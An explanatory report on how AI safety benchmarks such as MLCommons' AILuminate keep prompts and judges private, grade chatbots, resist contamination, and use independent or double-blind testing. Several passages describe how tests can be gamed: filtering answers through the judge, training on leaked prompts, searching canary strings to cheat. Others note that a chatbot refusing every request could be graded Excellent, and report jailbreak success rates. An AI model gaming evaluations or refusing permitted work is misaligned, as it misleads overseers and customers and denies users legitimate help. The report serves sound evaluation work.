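MLCommons combines open and private material in AILuminate, its safety benchmark for chatbots. The English version has 24,000 prompts in 12 categories, including violent crime, self-harm and privacy. MLCommons drew two sets of 12,000 at random from the same pool, one for practice and one for official grades. It also holds prompts in reserve.

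MLCommons sometimes calls the practice set public, but only a tenth of it is free to download. Developers have to ask for the rest. MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* lists four ways to take the test:

| Version | Prompts | Judge | What the developer learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demo | 10% of the practice set | Llama Guard | Result for each prompt |
| Offline practice | Full practice set | An open model such as Llama Guard | Result for each prompt |
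| Online practice | A random half of the prompts | MLCommons' private judge | Result for each prompt, but no right to publish under MLCommons' name |
| Official | All 12,000 hidden prompts | MLCommons' private judge | Grades only |

The private judge is a group of models that together decide whether an answer is unsafe. MLCommons keeps the judge's design secret because a developer could otherwise use it to filter its own chatbot's answers, and the chatbot could then get a perfect score even if it still gave some unsafe answers.

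The grade depends on how a chatbot compares with a reference:

relative score = chatbot's share of unsafe answers ÷ reference's share of unsafe answers

To set the reference, MLCommons takes the two safest models it has tested that have fewer than 15 billion parameters and fairly open weights, and uses the worse of their two scores. Suppose the reference gives unsafe answers to 2% of the 12,000 prompts, or 240. The grades would then work out as follows:

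| Grade | Rule | Unsafe answers in this example |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | No more than 0.1% of all answers | 0–12 |
| Very Good | No more than half the reference's share | 13–120 |
| Good | Between half and one and a half times the reference | 121–359 |
| Fair | One and a half to three times the reference | 360–719 |
| Poor | At least three times the reference | 720 or more |

This helps small developers in one respect, because they don't have to match a frontier model to get a grade of Good. But a chatbot that refused every request could be graded Excellent, since AILuminate doesn't measure usefulness. The judge is also more likely to call a safe answer unsafe than to call an unsafe answer safe, and its errors can be large enough to change a system's grade.

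MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* grades 15 systems, mostly from 2024. Four were Very Good, eight Good, two Fair and one Poor. Google's Gemma 2 9B, which anyone can download, did better than GPT-4o. Two Mistral models were Fair on their own and Good with a filter on their output. The Poor grade went to an early OLMo model from Ai2. MLCommons had included that model as a control because it was older and had less safety training, so its grade is weak evidence about small developers in general.

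In MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*, 35 of 39 systems got a lower grade when attacked with jailbreaks, six of them by two grades. None did better than Good. MLCommons withheld the systems' names because the test was still a draft. That spares developers embarrassment, but customers can't use the results to choose a chatbot.

### Who controls the hidden test?

Large AI companies helped design AILuminate. Its many contributors include people from Google, Meta and NVIDIA, and one of its three chairs worked at Google. Sponsors could also choose to include their systems in the first published results.

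MLCommons says that its directors must act in the organisation's interest and that several outside suppliers wrote the prompts. Its board includes people from universities and small companies. The hidden prompts also seem fairly well protected from the companies involved. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) says that suppliers worked under strict non-disclosure rules and that MLCommons didn't share the prompts broadly with the working group. But the group did help decide which hazards to test, so companies could influence the test even if they never saw the prompts.

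MLCommons can permanently ban a system whose developer breaks the rules, for example by training it to refuse anything on the tested topics. A developer also can't use a grade to advertise a version with different safety features. These rules would be much harder to enforce if anyone could run the test themselves.

Even hidden prompts become less useful over time. Each official test sends them to the developer's system, where they could be logged and later used for training. Models also improve until the prompts no longer separate good models from bad ones. MLCommons (2026) cites AILuminate's longevity score of 75 out of 100 on BenchRisk, a framework for judging benchmarks. The median for the 26 benchmarks assessed was 5. MLCommons calls BenchRisk independent, but AILuminate's designers had already completed an early questionnaire about similar failures, which may have given them an advantage.

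### Who gets access, and who can check the questions?

Requiring users to apply for access is a milder form of secrecy. MLCommons does this for most of its practice set. Owners can turn away obvious criminals and keep a record of who has the data. But they can't easily tell a new start-up from a criminal posing as one, so they may favour applicants who are well known or have someone to vouch for them. Small developers would lose less if owners published their criteria and answered every application by a fixed date.

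Who benefits may also depend on who can pay. MLCommons' *Get Involved* lists "benchmark submissions and public results" among the benefits of membership for large companies. Before prices rose in June 2025, that membership cost $90,000 a year plus a $90,000 joining fee. Individuals and community groups can also ask for a test through an online form, and MLCommons doesn't list a price or say that they have to be members.

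Even with suitable prompts, an outsider may have trouble running a similar test, because thousands of harmful requests from one account look like abuse and a model provider may block them. MLCommons has agreements with providers that allow it to send its prompts, but a student with an ordinary account has no such agreement.

Private items are also harder to check. Golchin and Wetter could find the near-identical requests in AdvBench only because the set was public. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from the Canadian government department ISED, proposes that evaluators explain what a test is for, how it works, which model and settings they used, and how uncertain the results are. These details help readers interpret a score, but they won't reveal a badly written question.

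A public sample can reveal common faults in a test. If one in ten AILuminate prompts had some fault, the 1,200 free prompts should contain about 120 examples, provided they are typical of the full set. A rare fault would be easier to miss.

### Keeping a public test useful

A marker string, or canary, lets an author publish the whole test, because developers can search their training data for the string and remove any file that contains it. This takes almost no effort and keeps the test open to everyone. The string can also reveal that developers missed a file, since a model that can complete it was probably trained on a document containing it, though not necessarily on the test itself.

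Marker strings fail when someone copies the test questions into an article without the string. They also depend on honesty, because a developer that wants to cheat can search for the string to find the test. MLCommons says that even companies with policies against training on test data have difficulty keeping it out of their enormous training datasets. A laboratory that removes all marked files may therefore score lower than a competitor that leaves them in.

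Test authors can also replace prompts that leak or become too easy. Jailbreak Distillation, a 2025 method from researchers at Johns Hopkins University and Microsoft, aims to make this easy for safety tests. On 13 models that the researchers hadn't used to build the test, the new prompts exposed unsafe behaviour more effectively than existing safety benchmarks did.

Developers that trained on the old prompts lose their advantage when a new version appears. Small developers may also lose, because they have to pay for another run to keep their results current. Scores from different versions are comparable only if the versions are equally hard. MLCommons plans to track the difficulty of AILuminate's prompts with item response theory, the statistical method behind tests such as the SAT. It can then replace prompts that are no longer informative without changing the overall difficulty much.

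### Letting someone else run the test

An independent host can keep its questions private and still publish the scores. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* had 78 model reports and 17 benchmarks in late 2026. In its test of jailbreaks that seek help with chemical weapons, an attacker's first attempt had a 1.4% chance of working on OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and a 5.7% chance on Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon. Customers can compare the two models without relying on either company's own tests.

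Gray Swan has closer ties to some developers than to others, though. It collects attacks for its tests through public contests, and its partner laboratories may already have trained on similar attacks that it shared with them. Gray Swan could reduce the partners' advantage by testing with attacks it has never shared.

Hosts also tend to test well-known models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, compares how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak four frontier models. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for less than $300, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks. These results are useful to those models' customers, but a small developer with an unknown model gets no result.

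Some hosts mix public and private methods. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that combines four public tests with the company's own test of common attack techniques. Unlike AILuminate, it also measures whether a model answers harmless requests. A developer could still train on the public part, so it helps to look at the separate scores as well as the total.

A host normally has to show its questions to a closed model's owner, because the model runs on the owner's computers. In August 2026, Google DeepMind and several partners tried to avoid this with a test in which Google couldn't see the prompts and the evaluators couldn't see the model's weights (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*).

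The test ran in a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer that encrypts its memory so that even the computer's owner can't read it. Each side first checked a signed record of the software inside. Google then sent in the model, the evaluators sent in their prompts, and only the agreed results could leave. AVERI, a non-profit evaluator, used AILuminate prompts that no model had processed. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used private prompts about harmful content in Singapore.

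The evaluators still had to trust Google to some extent, because the enclave was in Google's cloud, Google's services helped verify the software, and AVERI couldn't inspect all the code that ran the model. The pilot used Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on a single processor, so it doesn't show that the method works for the largest models. Trask and colleagues say that legal agreements and code review are now a bigger obstacle than computing.

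When a small developer publishes its model's weights, an evaluator can download the model and run a secret test on its own computers. This makes such developers the easiest to test privately, provided an evaluator takes an interest in them.

### Should users have to contribute?

A host could require users to contribute something in return, as VirusTotal does. MLCommons plans to let volunteers from member organisations and approved members of the public write prompts for AILuminate, but it doesn't make contributions a condition of taking the test.

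A rule requiring contributions would stop frontier developers from using the test without contributing. But they could easily spare an engineer or hand over attacks they had already collected, while a start-up might have neither. A fairer rule would ask more of companies with more revenue and accept small contributions, such as a corrected translation. The host would also have to leave a developer's own prompts out of that developer's score, because the developer would have seen them in advance.

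### Who pays for a private test?

Hiding the questions doesn't make a test cheaper to run. For AILuminate, the cost may not matter much. If a chatbot's answers average 300 tokens, answering 12,000 prompts takes 3.6 million tokens. At the August 2026 prices used to estimate the cost of Petri, that would be about $5 for a cheap model and $70 to $110 for an expensive one, not counting the judge. Tests of agents cost far more.

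*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) analysed eight safety benchmarks and 192 models. For several of the benchmarks, about ten questions, chosen based on a model's earlier answers, were enough to estimate its full score, which cut the cost of testing by 97% to 99%. But a developer could more easily train a model on a few highly informative questions than on thousands, so a very short test probably needs to draw from a large hidden stock of such questions.

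Keeping test prompts private makes it harder for developers to fix the failures a test finds. A developer that does badly on AILuminate's official test learns which categories it did badly in, but not which prompts it failed. It has to look for similar failures in the practice set, and it needs staff who understand them. A small developer without such staff may get a poor grade and not know how to improve it.

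Free computing would solve only part of this problem. Suppose a programme paid the model fees for five Petri audits at each of 100 small developers. On the earlier assumptions, those fees would come to between $300,000 and $440,000. Reading the transcripts would take each developer 150 hours, or $1.5 million in total at $100 an hour, so the programme would cover only about a fifth of the full cost.

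Free hosted testing could help a developer more, because the host's staff would read the transcripts and explain the failures. The developer would also get an independent result to show customers. The host could keep its test questions hidden by writing new examples of each fault and sending those to the developer instead.

No programme seems to offer this to small developers and report how many have used it. NDIF provides free computing for interpretability, and the AI Safety Fund pays for academic projects, but both support research rather than safety checks on a start-up's product. NIST tests models on scientific tasks, such as reading images of quantum dots, but the quantum-dot table in its *AITE Test Results* lists a placeholder called "Example Model 1", which doesn't show how many developers have used the tests. Anyone can use the free AILuminate demo, but they have to run it and interpret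 the results themselves.
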